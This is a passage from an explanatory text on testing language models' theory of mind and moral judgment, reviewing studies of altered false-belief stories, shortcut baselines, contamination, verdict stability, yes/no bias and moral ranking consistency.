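Altered stories can end up in training data too. Ullman's transparent-bag story has been online since 2023, and many later papers describe it. A newer model may pass that item because its training data included descriptions of it, or because its developer trained it on such items. A tester can check by writing new stories that make the same change. If people find the published and new stories equally easy, but the model gets 95% of the published ones right and 60% of the new ones, it has probably learned the published ones.

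de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories for this reason. In one, a shoe box made of see-through cardboard holds toys but has "nike shoes" on its label. They report results only for the new stories, however, so we can't tell how much the old wording would have helped.

Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) wrote *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter about Kosinski's study. Scores rose so suddenly that they suspect developers trained the newer models specifically on theory-of-mind tasks. They suggest that this training would be detectable because the model would infer a false belief even when the container is transparent. This mistake would be good evidence that the model relies on a pattern, but it wouldn't show where the pattern came from. Shapira and colleagues point out that people seldom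 write about obvious things. A story about someone who sees a bag of popcorn and thinks it's popcorn is boring, so a model could learn from ordinary text to expect characters to be mistaken.

### How far can a program get without following the story?

In one of the tests that Shapira and colleagues used, each story about a possible faux pas comes with four questions. GPT-4 got 74% of the individual questions right, compared with 55% for a simple program that gives the most common answer to every question. But GPT-4 answered all four correctly for only 27% of the stories, compared with 30% for the program.

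Another check is to delete the story and ask only whether Mira will look for her violin in the wardrobe or the chest. If both answers are equally common in the answer key, a model should be right about half the time. If it's right 70% of the time, the questions contain clues to the answers.

Word statistics can also favour an answer. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* describes a study in which Trott and colleagues used GPT-3 to measure this for a false-belief task. They took the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities GPT-3 gave to the two possible answers. If GPT-3 gives "basket" a probability of 0.6 and "box" 0.2, the ratio is 3 and its natural logarithm is about 1.1. If the character's belief still helps predict people's answers after researchers take this number into account, word statistics of this kind don't fully explain how people answer.

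In a test of a language model, the word statistics should come from a much simpler method, such as counting which words occur together. GPT-3 might track beliefs to some extent, so its results can't show what is possible without tracking them. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), which draws on 41 open-weight models, reports that studies commonly find some sensitivity to characters' beliefs, but less than people show, and that small changes to the story disrupt it.

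A tester can also train a small model on part of a benchmark and test it on the rest. Soubki and Rambow (2025) did this with BERT, GPT-2 and a small version of Flan-T5 in *Machine Theory of Mind Needs Machine Validation*. The table gives the models' average scores.

| Benchmark and question | Average score after training |
|---|---|
| SimpleToM: what a character knows | 100% |
| SimpleToM: whether the character's behaviour is reasonable | 100% |
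| SimpleToM: what the character will do | 97% |
| BigToM, with or without the initial belief stated | 93% to 97% |
| Common-ToM, based on natural conversations | 61% |
| FANToM: yes-or-no questions | 66% |
| FANToM: choice of two beliefs | 49% |

GPT-2 probably didn't learn to understand minds from a few thousand short stories. A score of exactly 100% in every run suggests that it learned a very simple rule, such as one answer always being correct. Soubki and Rambow split the SimpleToM questions so that no story appeared in both training and testing. They don't mention doing this for BigToM, which has 25 versions of each scenario, so training on near copies of the test questions may have raised the score there.

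These results show that BigToM and SimpleToM contain patterns a small model can learn, or are at least unusually easy. They don't show that a large model uses the same patterns when it answers without such training. A low score by the small models also doesn't prove that a benchmark is free of shortcuts, since they may have missed them.

Soubki and Rambow also surveyed 16 studies of theory of mind in language models. Almost all had checked their questions for problems that people would notice, but fewer than half had looked for patterns that only a machine would exploit. Only studies that had not looked for such patterns found models scoring above people on any measure.

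This could mean that models beat people only where shortcuts are available. But 16 studies is a small sample, and four of them had no human baseline, so Soubki and Rambow had to guess whether the models did better than people. They also count Strachan and colleagues' study among those that skipped the checks, even though its new faux pas endings showed that LLaMA2-70B's excellent score came largely from a tendency to say "didn't know". That seems to be the kind of pattern these checks should find.

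### Changing the story

Suppose Mira puts her violin in the wardrobe and goes to lunch, and Tom moves it to the chest. The model is asked where Mira will look for it. If Mira watches the move through a glass door, the right answer changes from the wardrobe to the chest. If Tom moves a cello instead, or it's raining outside, the right answer stays the same. A model that has learned "the owner is always mistaken" will fail when Mira watches. If the rain changes its answer, the model is sensitive to details that don't matter.

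An extra space in the prompt can change a model's answer. Ullman first reported that GPT-3.5 also failed to infer what Sam loves eating when told she was delighted to find the transparent bag. That prompt had two spaces before one of its sentences, and GPT-3.5 favoured chocolate over popcorn, the right answer, by 53% to 39%. With a single space, it favoured popcorn by 58% to 36%.

The tester should also alter some items so that a character is mistaken. Otherwise, as with the stories about the cat, a model can pass all the altered items by stating the facts.

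In *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026) wrote seven basic stories by hand and changed each in up to ten ways. They tested six open-weight models from 2023 and 2024, including Llama 3 70B and Mixtral. Each model answered once directly and once after a chain of thought in which it wrote down, sentence by sentence, what the character believed. The table shows the average scores for the original stories and seven of the changes.

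| Change | Direct answer | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 90% |
| Irrelevant details | 67% | 79% |
| The question is about another character | 72% | 77% |
| A known trickster gives false information | 36% | 61% |
| The container is transparent | 39% | 44% |
| "On" replaces "in" | 33% | 24% |
| The object changes by itself | 56% | 44% |
| The character infers the contents from someone's feelings | 38% | 26% |

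The models did much worse when the container was transparent or when an object was on something instead of in it. Even Llama 3 70B, which answered all the original questions correctly, got only 43% right with a transparent container. Irrelevant details made no difference to the direct answers, so the models weren't simply confused by longer stories.

Chain of thought helped most with the trickster but worsened results on several other changes. In one of the stories about feelings, Esther has told her parents that she loves chocolate truffles and dislikes other sweets, even licorice. They give her a closed box that rattles as if it holds small sweets, with a card saying they are sure she'll like it. The box contains licorice, but Esther should expect truffles. To work this out, the model has to combine the card with what she told her parents. Nickel and colleagues suspect that a model working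 sentence by sentence gives too little weight to early details such as her preferences. The fixed format may partly explain the worse results, so they don't show that chain of thought is bad for such questions generally.

The researchers also compared each chain of thought with the sequence of beliefs they considered correct. Models were more likely to answer correctly when the chain was correct, with correlations from 0.31 to 0.58. Wrong steps may have caused the wrong answers, but a difficult story could also cause both. Mixtral's answers improved even when its chains of thought were wrong, so correct reasoning can't explain all of its improvement.

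Judging from the percentages, each model probably answered only about 8 to 14 false-belief questions per change, so a single answer could move its score by 7 to 12 points. The averages over six models are steadier, but they depend on the same few stories. Nickel and colleagues also did not test people on any of these questions.

### Comparing pairs, and comparing models with people

Suppose a model answers 100 original questions and an altered version of each, with these results:

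| | Altered right | Altered wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 68 | 22 | 90 |
| Original wrong | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The model scores 90% on the originals and 70% on the altered questions. To find out whether the drop could easily be due to chance, we can use McNemar's test, which looks only at the pairs where one answer is right and the other wrong. There are 24 of these. If the change made no difference, each would be equally likely to go either way, so we would expect about 12 of each kind. The test statistic is

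(22 − 2)² ÷ (22 + 2) = 400 ÷ 24 = 16.7.

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than about 5% of the time. A split as uneven as 22 to 2 would occur by chance only about once in 28,000 tries, so the alteration almost certainly affected the model.

Each pair has to come from a different story. If a tester asks about 14 stories 20 times each, the 280 pairs of answers still cover only 14 stories, and one badly written story can cause 20 errors.

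McNemar's test can't show why the score fell. If people's scores on the same pairs fall only from 95% to 93%, the altered stories are hardly more difficult for them, and the model's 20-point drop needs another explanation. If people's scores fall to 75%, the alterations may make the questions harder or less clear. The tester should compare the results for each kind of change, since people may find one easy and another confusing.

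Strachan and colleagues gave versions of Ullman's altered tasks to 757 people, who failed half of them. The researchers couldn't tell whether people and models were following the familiar script or overlooking physical facts, such as that someone can see into a transparent container.

### When the altered question is at fault

Some of the altered stories have no clear right answer. If Sam can't read the label or see into the bag, she has no reason to believe it holds either chocolate or popcorn. A tester who offers only those two options can't fairly score the answer. "She doesn't know" should be one of the options, or the story should give Sam another way to find out.

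Other stories may have a clear answer but require more than tracking beliefs. To answer the question about the transparent bag, a model has to infer that Sam looks at the bag, sees the popcorn and recognises it. Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tried to find the step at which models failed. They took 14 stories about transparent containers and wrote versions that each spelled out one step. In one story, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream with a label that says "jam", and the model has to say which of the two she loves eating. The table shows how often the June 2023 version of GPT-4 was right.

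| Wording | Correct |
|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| She also recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She also visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She also recognises what is inside | 90% |

The wording about recognising the label has the same structure as the one about recognising the contents, so the extra sentence alone doesn't explain the improvement to 90%. GPT-3.5 reached only 54% with the most helpful wording.

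Keller and Eisenmann take these results as evidence that many errors come from gaps in a model's knowledge of the world, since a model trained on text has never seen a transparent bag. But telling GPT-4 that anyone could see inside didn't help at all. GPT-4 seems to have had more trouble inferring that Anna would look and recognise the ice cream. Pi and colleagues say that inference is arguably part of theory of mind, so they conclude that GPT-4 was doing more than matching patterns but was still less reliable than people.

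The most helpful wording also leaves little to infer, since someone who recognises ice cream knows it's ice cream. In the story, Anna reads the label and is delighted, which could misleadingly suggest that the word "jam" pleased her. Shapira and colleagues make the related point that models trained to be helpful may treat every detail in a story as being there for a reason.

These objections apply to some alterations more than others. A model that can't say what is visible through clear plastic may be wrong about Sam because it knows too little about the physical world. This explanation is much weaker if the model answers that control question correctly. Poor physical knowledge can't explain a mistake about Mark, who moved the cat himself, or about Sam in the version where she wrote the label herself.

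GPT-4's 69% on questions about the person who moved the object is therefore better evidence of a shortcut than its 0% with transparent containers. When the six models that Nickel and colleagues tested answered directly, they did no worse on average if the question was about another character, so they weren't simply assuming that everyone is mistaken. But with a chain of thought, they averaged 77% on these questions, compared with 90% on the originals. Human errors are a good defence of a model only on the alterations that people also fail, so people's errors on transparent containers wouldn't excuse a model that gets Mark's belief wrong.

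### What training on these tasks teaches

A small Llama model trained on ExploreToM stories improved greatly on ToMi but not on the conversations in FANToM. This result and GPT-2's near-perfect scores on BigToM suggest that training can easily teach a model the structure of a particular test. To show that a model has learned more, researchers would have to test it on different plots and formats, with both true-belief controls and false-belief questions.

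The controls matter especially for reasoning models. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from a 2025 study in which Hyunwoo Kim and others tested models on reworded ToMi questions. Users can choose how much reasoning OpenAI's o3-mini does before it answers.

| Model | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% | 81% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 60% | 68% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 36% | 68% |
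| o3-mini, low effort | 63% | 66% | 64% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 100% | 29% | 64% |

With more reasoning, o3-mini became almost perfect at false-belief questions and much worse at true-belief ones, while its average stayed at 64%. It seems to have become more likely to say that characters were mistaken, whether or not they were. By contrast, when OpenAI's o1 reasoned more, its true-belief score rose from 37% to 49% and its false-belief score stayed above 95%. Some ToMi stories are ambiguous, and the comparison has no human scores, so some of the errors may be caused by the stories rather than the models.

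de Haan and colleagues suggest that training in reasoning makes models find the right answer more reliably but doesn't give them new abilities. They base this partly on research into reasoning training in general, which found that it mostly helps with problems the original model could already solve some of the time. Their own evidence is that a Claude model did better on altered stories with its reasoning turned on than with it turned off. As they acknowledge, turning reasoning off doesn't give us the model as it was before that training.

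A better test would give the original model and the trained one many attempts at each question. If the original eventually solved just as many questions, the training would mainly have made the model more reliable. The questions would need open-ended answers, because a model that guesses between two options will almost certainly be right at least once in 20 attempts.

### Newer models on the old alterations

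de Haan and colleagues tried seven of Ullman's eight changes, in new stories, on GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini. All of these are reasoning models, and all have since been replaced by newer ones. Claude got full marks on five of the changes, including the see-through shoe box, the trusted friend and the character who wrote the label. The other models passed most of these as well, so they did much better than GPT-3.5 had in 2023.

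With reasoning turned off, Claude's first answer was sometimes wrong. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes". Claude answered that Jake would believe the label. When the researchers asked why, Claude corrected its answer, pointing out that Jake had just put the toys there himself. The researchers gave partial credit for corrections like this, so the scores don't always reflect the first answer.

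No model passed either of the other two altered stories. In one story, Lin moves a flower from a transparent bag of water to an aquarium while Adu is at school. In the other, Lin moves it from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase. Only GPT-5 got partial credit, and only for the aquarium story. In its reasoning about the suitcase, Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest.

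This looks like a clear case of a model recognising a pattern and missing the change. The researchers offer another explanation, that the change is obvious only to someone who can picture the scene. But every model recognised that Jake could see into the transparent shoe box, so the models could at least use the idea of transparency in a simpler story.

The wording may also have misled the models. Jake must be looking at the box because he is reading its label, but Adu only enters the room, and the story adds that he doesn't know what happened while he was away. At that moment, he could still think the flower is on the chest. In Ullman's version, John looks around the room before the question. De Haan and colleagues left that sentence out, used only one story for each change and didn't test people. Restoring the sentence and testing people on both versions would show how much of the failure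 comes from the wording.

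## Testing whether moral verdicts stay the same when they should

A tester can check moral verdicts without an answer key by changing details that make no moral difference and seeing whether the verdict stays the same. For example, people who disagree about whether Rosa is to blame can still agree that it doesn't matter whether she was cooking on a Tuesday or a Wednesday. A model that blames her on one day and excuses her on the other has therefore made a mistake, whichever verdict is right.

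The tester also has to make changes that should alter the verdict, as with altered false-belief stories. A model that excuses everyone will give the same verdict whatever the day of the week, but it will also excuse Rosa when the story is changed so that she watched her flatmate refill the jar. These invented figures show how often three models change their verdict.

| Model | Rosa cooks on a Wednesday | Rosa saw her flatmate refill the jar |
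|---|---|---|
| Excuses everyone | 0% | 0% |
| Reacts to any change | 40% | 45% |
| Responds to what Rosa knew | 3% | 85% |

The first model would score perfectly on a test that changed only the day. Models can also answer the same question differently when asked twice, so the tester has to repeat the unaltered question to measure how often the verdict changes by itself.

### Retelling everyday quarrels

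*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested whether moral verdicts stay the same using 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 11 altered versions of each post. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B then judged whether the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one was to blame, or gave no verdict.

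| Kind of edit | Example | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | Adding that the weather was unusually warm | 7.5% |
| Persuasion | Adding "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 10.8% |
| Point of view | Telling the story in the third person | 24.3% |

When the researchers asked about each unaltered post three times, the models gave more than one verdict on 8.3% of posts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits had no more effect than asking again. But the edits may have had a small effect, because three answers are more likely to include a disagreement than one new answer is to differ from the usual verdict. A fairer figure for chance variation is probably between a third and two-thirds of 8.3%.

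Changing the point of view clearly affected verdicts more than chance would, but some of the effect may have other causes. The instructions also changed to suit each format. The researchers acknowledge that retelling a story can change how deliberate an act seems. The forum's readers usually side with the narrator, so removing the forum's typical language may have removed a hint about which verdict is common there. The study has no human comparison, so we don't know how often people would change their verdicts.

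Verdicts that blamed everyone or no one changed 2.7 times as often as those that blamed one side. The exact ratio is doubtful because the rates given for the individual verdicts are too high to fit the overall rate of 12.4%. It is still plausible that these verdicts change more often, since models also changed their verdicts more on posts where they had been inconsistent before any edit. These are the cases where a user is most likely to want advice.

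The models blamed narrators more when they criticized themselves, and also when they justified themselves, although the researchers had expected self-justification to reduce blame. In one post, a man questions his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one. When his closing question about whether he was in the wrong was replaced with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models blamed him.

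Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that the models treat self-criticism as honest and self-defence as suspicious. A simpler explanation is that the edits removed signs of doubt or regret, such as "I felt bad for blowing up" in another post. A human reader might also be harder on someone who shows no remorse, so a changed verdict here isn't necessarily a mistake.

The researchers also changed how they asked the question. On 100 unaltered posts, 22.8% of verdicts changed when the models had to give an explanation first, and 22.5% changed when the instructions were moved to the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions for a model. When the models received only the post, with no request for a verdict, 55% changed. In these replies, the narrator alone got the blame 9.2% of the time, compared with 38.2% when the models had to choose a verdict first.

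From these figures, the researchers concluded that how the question is asked matters more than how the story is told. But they had chosen these posts so that the four main verdicts were equally common. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other person, and that verdict was the most stable, so the smaller sample had a larger share of unstable cases. The 55% figure also depends on how another model classified free-form replies, and two people who sorted a sample of these replies agreed on the exact verdict only 66% of the time.

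Reasoning models were not much more consistent. OpenAI's o3-mini, Claude with extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B changed 19.4% of their verdicts on a similar sample.

### Answering "no" to both questions

In an example from 404 Media, you're on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. Do you leave the call to help? Do you stay on the call instead of helping? Answering "no" to both questions gives no usable advice.

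Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that most of the models they tested had a bias of this kind. Their first study compared models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. According to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, the models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. The models recommended inaction more often than people did. A second study, with 474 people, confirmed this and also found the bias towards "no" in the models but not in people. A third, with 491 people, found both biases again in dilemmas adapted from Reddit.

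A model that changes its advice because an answer contains the word "no" has failed, since that wording has no moral significance. A bias toward inaction is less clearly a failure, because the difference between acting and letting something happen may matter morally, and people also tend to prefer inaction. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* points out that in standard dilemmas, saving more people usually requires action, so a person who refuses may be following a moral rule or just avoiding action. Cheung and colleagues could distinguish these explanations because the models they tested preferred inaction whether or not the action broke a rule.

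People also object more to harm that requires personal force, as in the footbridge case, and *A moral Turing test* reports that two GPT-3.5 models showed the same pattern. This agreement with people doesn't settle whether personal force should affect the verdict.

In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot had both biases. The version without fine-tuning had neither, nor did Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Chatbot training is therefore the likely source of the biases. Centaur had learned from people's answers, so its result mainly shows that fine-tuning doesn't have to produce them.

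*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models leaned towards "no", whether the word expressed agreement or disagreement. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that changing the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" affected models' moral choices. They argue that some earlier conclusions about models' moral preferences don't hold up.

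In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) examined whether a model that seems to favour "no" prefers the word itself, its position in the list of options, or rejecting whatever the question proposes. Huang varied these separately for ten newer models and 20 dilemmas, in 1.35 million trials. On a scale where −1 means always answering "no" and 0 means no bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off scored −0.91. A preference for the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this, and a preference for the option printed last accounted for the other −0.21. Reasoning removed most of the bias.

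GPT-5.6-Luna with reasoning off scored −0.08, apparently almost unbiased. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, the model tended strongly to affirm whatever the question proposed (0.42 out of a possible 1). A bias towards the word "no" may have hidden this in the ordinary test. Newer models therefore don't all share the bias that Cheung and colleagues reported, and asking a question in two opposite ways won't always reveal a model's bias.

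Huang solved this by having the model state its decision in its own words and another model classify it. Two classifiers from different companies agreed on 99.3% of the answers. These classifications were far more reliable than those of the free-form replies to van Nuenen and Sachdeva's posts, probably because Huang's models had to choose between two courses of action, while the others received no instructions.

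### Unpleasant smells and unrelated conversations

Some experiments suggest that trivial circumstances can affect how people behave. People seem to be more helpful when they smell cinnamon rolls and less helpful when they hear a lawnmower, though critics question such experiments. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) recounts this research and looks for a similar effect in language models. Shaw and colleagues collected 30 short stories and 30 pictures that were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant, such as a story about a picnic or a foul smell, and put them before moral questions.

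They tested GPT-4.1 and three small open-weight models on the stories. In difficult dilemmas, a story changed the probability that a model would choose a given action by an average of 10 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model. Unpleasant stories also affected easy cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. After an unpleasant story, Llama 3.2 3B was about 30 points less likely to choose the right action.

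Most of Llama's drop came from adding any extra text, since unpleasant stories lowered the probability of the right action by at most 9 points more than neutral ones did in any model. Unpleasantness seems to have had a larger effect on Gemma 3 4B when it judged other people's behaviour. Its probability of answering "wrong" was 53 points higher after an unpleasant story than after a neutral one.

Telling the models to ignore irrelevant circumstances didn't reliably help. Qwen3 4B's chain of thought suggests one reason, since it included reasoning about what someone would probably do after a bad experience with a roommate. That is a reasonable way to predict behaviour but a poor way to decide what is right. GPT-4.1 showed smaller effects than the other models, and the results may not apply to the strongest current models.

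In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (July 2026), Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues gave the same short stories to eight larger models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked the models to list the morally relevant features of each case rather than give a verdict. They used 1,000 cases and added distracting stories, irrelevant details or unrelated chat histories.

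A program compared two lists by matching each feature with the one closest in meaning in the other list and averaging the similarities. Lists for the same case with and without distractions had an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for unrelated cases, depending on the model. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but the researchers conclude that the moral content stayed largely the same. Lists from a much weaker model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, were sometimes no more similar than its lists for unrelated cases, so the method can detect at least severe failures.

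It may miss smaller ones. Suppose a model lists six features of Rosa's case, and the distraction makes it forget that she thought the jar held sesame paste. If the other five have matches of 0.95 and the missing one has a best match of 0.65, the average is

(5 × 0.95 + 0.65) ÷ 6 = 0.90.

The model has dropped the fact that excuses Rosa, yet it still scores higher than any model's average in the study. Two lists for the same case without the distraction would be a more informative comparison than unrelated cases.

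Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that a model could also pass by giving the same vague list for everything. Their result is more encouraging than that of their 2025 experiment, in which irrelevant facts made some models worse than people at identifying what mattered. But the two studies used different models, and in the earlier one people judged the quality of the answers, while this one measured only whether the answers stayed similar. A model can also list the same features both times but weigh them differently, so stable lists don't guarantee stable verdicts.

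### Changes that should make a difference

A person who wouldn't smuggle an illegal medicine for a stranger might do it for their own child. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested whether details like this change language models' moral judgments. They started with 302 dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule for a good reason, and made up to three new versions of each. One spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and the third made the victims relatives or friends.

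Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. The researchers also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas, and people's answers changed by similar amounts. Being close to the victims had the largest effect on people (12.2 points), followed by vivid suffering (10.5) and stated benefits (8.3). Most models, by contrast, responded most strongly to stated benefits.

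Models that agreed with people on the original dilemmas didn't always change their answers on the same dilemmas as people did. GPT-4o mini gave the same kind of answer as people in 65% of the original dilemmas, but its changes correlated with theirs at only 0.28 to 0.50. OpenHermes, a small model, matched people on 35% of the originals, but its changes correlated with theirs at 0.61 when the suffering was vivid.

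It's harder to agree on what should change a verdict than on what shouldn't. Philosophers disagree, for example, about whether we owe more to our families than to strangers. A vivid description of suffering might help readers see how serious the harm is, or it might distort their judgment. If testers use human responses to decide what should change a verdict, they are again treating people's opinions as the answer key, this time for changes in verdicts rather than the verdicts themselves.

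All three changes also favor breaking the rule, so a model that became more willing to break rules whenever a story got longer would seem sensitive to context. Shaw and colleagues' results with neutral stories make this a real possibility, at least for small models. A stronger test would add an irrelevant sentence of the same length to some dilemmas and a reason to follow the rule to others.

### Ranking moral wrongs

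If a model says that injuring someone is worse than betraying a friend, and that betraying a friend is worse than insulting a leader, it should also say that injuring someone is worse than insulting a leader. This property is called transitivity. If the model instead says the insult is worse than the injury, no ranking from worst to least bad can fit all three answers.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested the consistency of five models' moral verdicts between January and April 2026. Each model compared short descriptions of seven kinds of wrong, two at a time, and said which was worse. The seven kinds were physical harm, emotional harm, unfairness, disloyalty, disrespect for authority, restricting someone's freedom and violating something sacred or pure. Each model compared every pair in both orders, using six sets of descriptions, which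 gave 12 sets of answers per model.

Of the 60 sets, 36 fitted a single ranking. Only 8 did when the model also had to give at least 90% probability to the answer matching the ranking in every pair. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets fitting a ranking and 6 meeting the stricter standard. Wasson and colleagues see this as weak and unstable evidence of ranking.

The result looks better when compared with guessing. Each set has 21 comparisons, so there are 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, possible combinations of answers. Only 5,040 of these rank the seven wrongs consistently, so a model that answered at random would produce a consistent ranking in about one set in 416. The models' choices therefore had a good deal of structure, even though a single misplaced answer could make a set fail.

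Reversing the order of the two descriptions is more disruptive. In 26 of 30 cases, it changed the ranking, whether the choices fit a ranking at all, or how they failed to fit one. In one set, Grok 4.1 Fast ranked physical harm as the worst wrong, but when the order was reversed, it ranked only one wrong as less bad than physical harm. People's moral judgments also depend on order, and Wasson and colleagues didn't test people on these questions, so we can't say how much worse the models are. An earlier study did find that people's moral choices were generally transitive under suitable statistical models.

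Many testers average a model's answers before looking for a ranking. Wasson and colleagues found that averaging made four of the five models appear to have similar, consistent rankings, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. For three of these models, the averaged ranking didn't match any of their 12 separate sets.

| How often the model says that... | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
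|---|---|---|---|
| Injury is worse than betrayal | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Betrayal is worse than insult | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Injury is worse than insult | 40% | 90% | 65% |

The majority answers form a cycle in both sets, but the averages give a consistent ranking of injury, betrayal and insult. This is a good reason not to average over different stories before testing for consistency. Averaging over the two orders of the same pair is easier to defend, because it helps cancel a preference for whichever description comes first. Wasson and colleagues averaged over stories and order together, so their result doesn't show that averaging over order alone is misleading.

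The researchers also read the models' choices from the probabilities of the first token, so the models answered without reasoning first. Because the descriptions of physical harm were always more severe than those of disloyalty, the averaged rankings may partly reflect the severity of the examples rather than how the models rank the values.

### Lofty reasons for every dilemma

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg described six stages of moral development. At the first two, people reason about punishment and self-interest, at the next two about other people's expectations and about rules, and at the last two about social contracts and universal principles. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used these stages to classify more than 600 answers from 13 models to six well-known dilemmas. In one, the Heinz dilemma, a man must decide whether to steal a drug that could save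 his dying wife.

About 86% of the answers were at stages 5 and 6. Roughly 20% of human adults reason at those stages, and about half reason at stage 4. Across the six dilemmas, the models' average ranged from 5.28 for one about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem. Kasat and colleagues suggest that training has taught models to sound morally mature without the reasoning that such language normally expresses, which they call "moral ventriloquism".

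The similar scores don't show that the models ignored the differences between dilemmas, because Kohlberg's stages classify the kind of reason someone gives. A thoughtful person could appeal to principles in all six cases while giving different reasons and reaching different verdicts. The researchers also cite a consistency statistic above 0.90, but as they describe the calculation, it measures whether the same models score higher than others on each dilemma. It would be just as high if every model dropped a full stage on the stolen-food dilemma.

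A scale of human development is also a poor fit for language models. If children move through Kohlberg's stages, they do so as they grow up, whereas a model learns from the writing of people at every stage, including philosophers who discuss these same dilemmas. There's no obvious reason for a model to reason like an average adult, or for larger models to resemble older children. A third of the prompts told the model to answer as a moral philosopher, but that raised the average score only from 5.20 to 5.61, so it can't explain the high scores by itself. An ordinary adult might also score higher in a carefully written essay than in an interview.

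The evidence is mixed on whether training models to be helpful and harmless caused the lofty language. Kasat and colleagues say that Qwen3-30B Coder, a programming model that probably had less of this training, used sparser moral language and had a lower stage score than comparable general models. But in their own figures it averages 5.33, while Qwen3-32B, a general model of similar size, averages 5.00. The three models that assigned the stages had also had such training and might rate talk of rights and dignity too highly. They agreed closely, but they could share this tendency, and no people checked their classifications.

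Some models produced high-stage reasons for choices that the researchers associated with stages 3 and 4, which may be a more serious problem. This mismatch was largest for GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest for the large reasoning models. It is a contradiction to argue that saving a life outweighs the law and then conclude that Heinz shouldn't steal the drug. But choices don't belong to stages in the way that reasons do, because someone can refuse to steal out of fear of prison or out of a principled belief that laws should apply equally to everyone.

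To show a contradiction, a tester would have to compare the choice the argument supports with the choice the model makes. Kasat and colleagues propose writing pairs of dilemmas in which the most impressive-sounding argument conflicts with the right action. Human readers could then judge which choice each argument supports, without knowing what the model chose.

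## Testing whether the model uses what it infers

A model can correctly say that Rosa didn't know about the peanut butter but, when asked whether she did wrong, blame her as if she had known. Explicit inference means stating a person's mental state when asked directly, while applied inference means using that mental state, unprompted, to predict, judge or act. Most of the belief questions described so far test explicit inference. A tutor or personal assistant also needs applied inference, since its users will seldom ask what somebody believes.

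### Mouldy crisps at the till

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested both with the same stories. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps inside, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and heads for the till. The model gets three questions:

1. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No.)
2. Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? (Pay.)
3. She paid for them. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

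The benchmark has 1,147 such two-sentence stories. They leave out words like "sees" and "thinks", so the model has to work out that nobody can see through a crisp can. Other stories involve second-hand goods with hidden faults, or a pupil who cheats in an exam on another floor. Language models wrote 3,600 stories, and Gu and colleagues kept only those in which three crowdworkers found no problems.

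They tested 21 models, including GPT-5 in the version published in 2026. The table shows the percentage of right answers for six of them.

| Model | What the person knows | What the person will do | Whether the act was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
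| o1-preview (September 2024) | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

All six models nearly always recognised that the person didn't know. They were worse at predicting what the person would do, and worse still at judging it. GPT-5 did worse at both than o1-preview, which OpenAI had released almost a year earlier, so newer models didn't always do better. GPT-5's scores may not apply to its successors.

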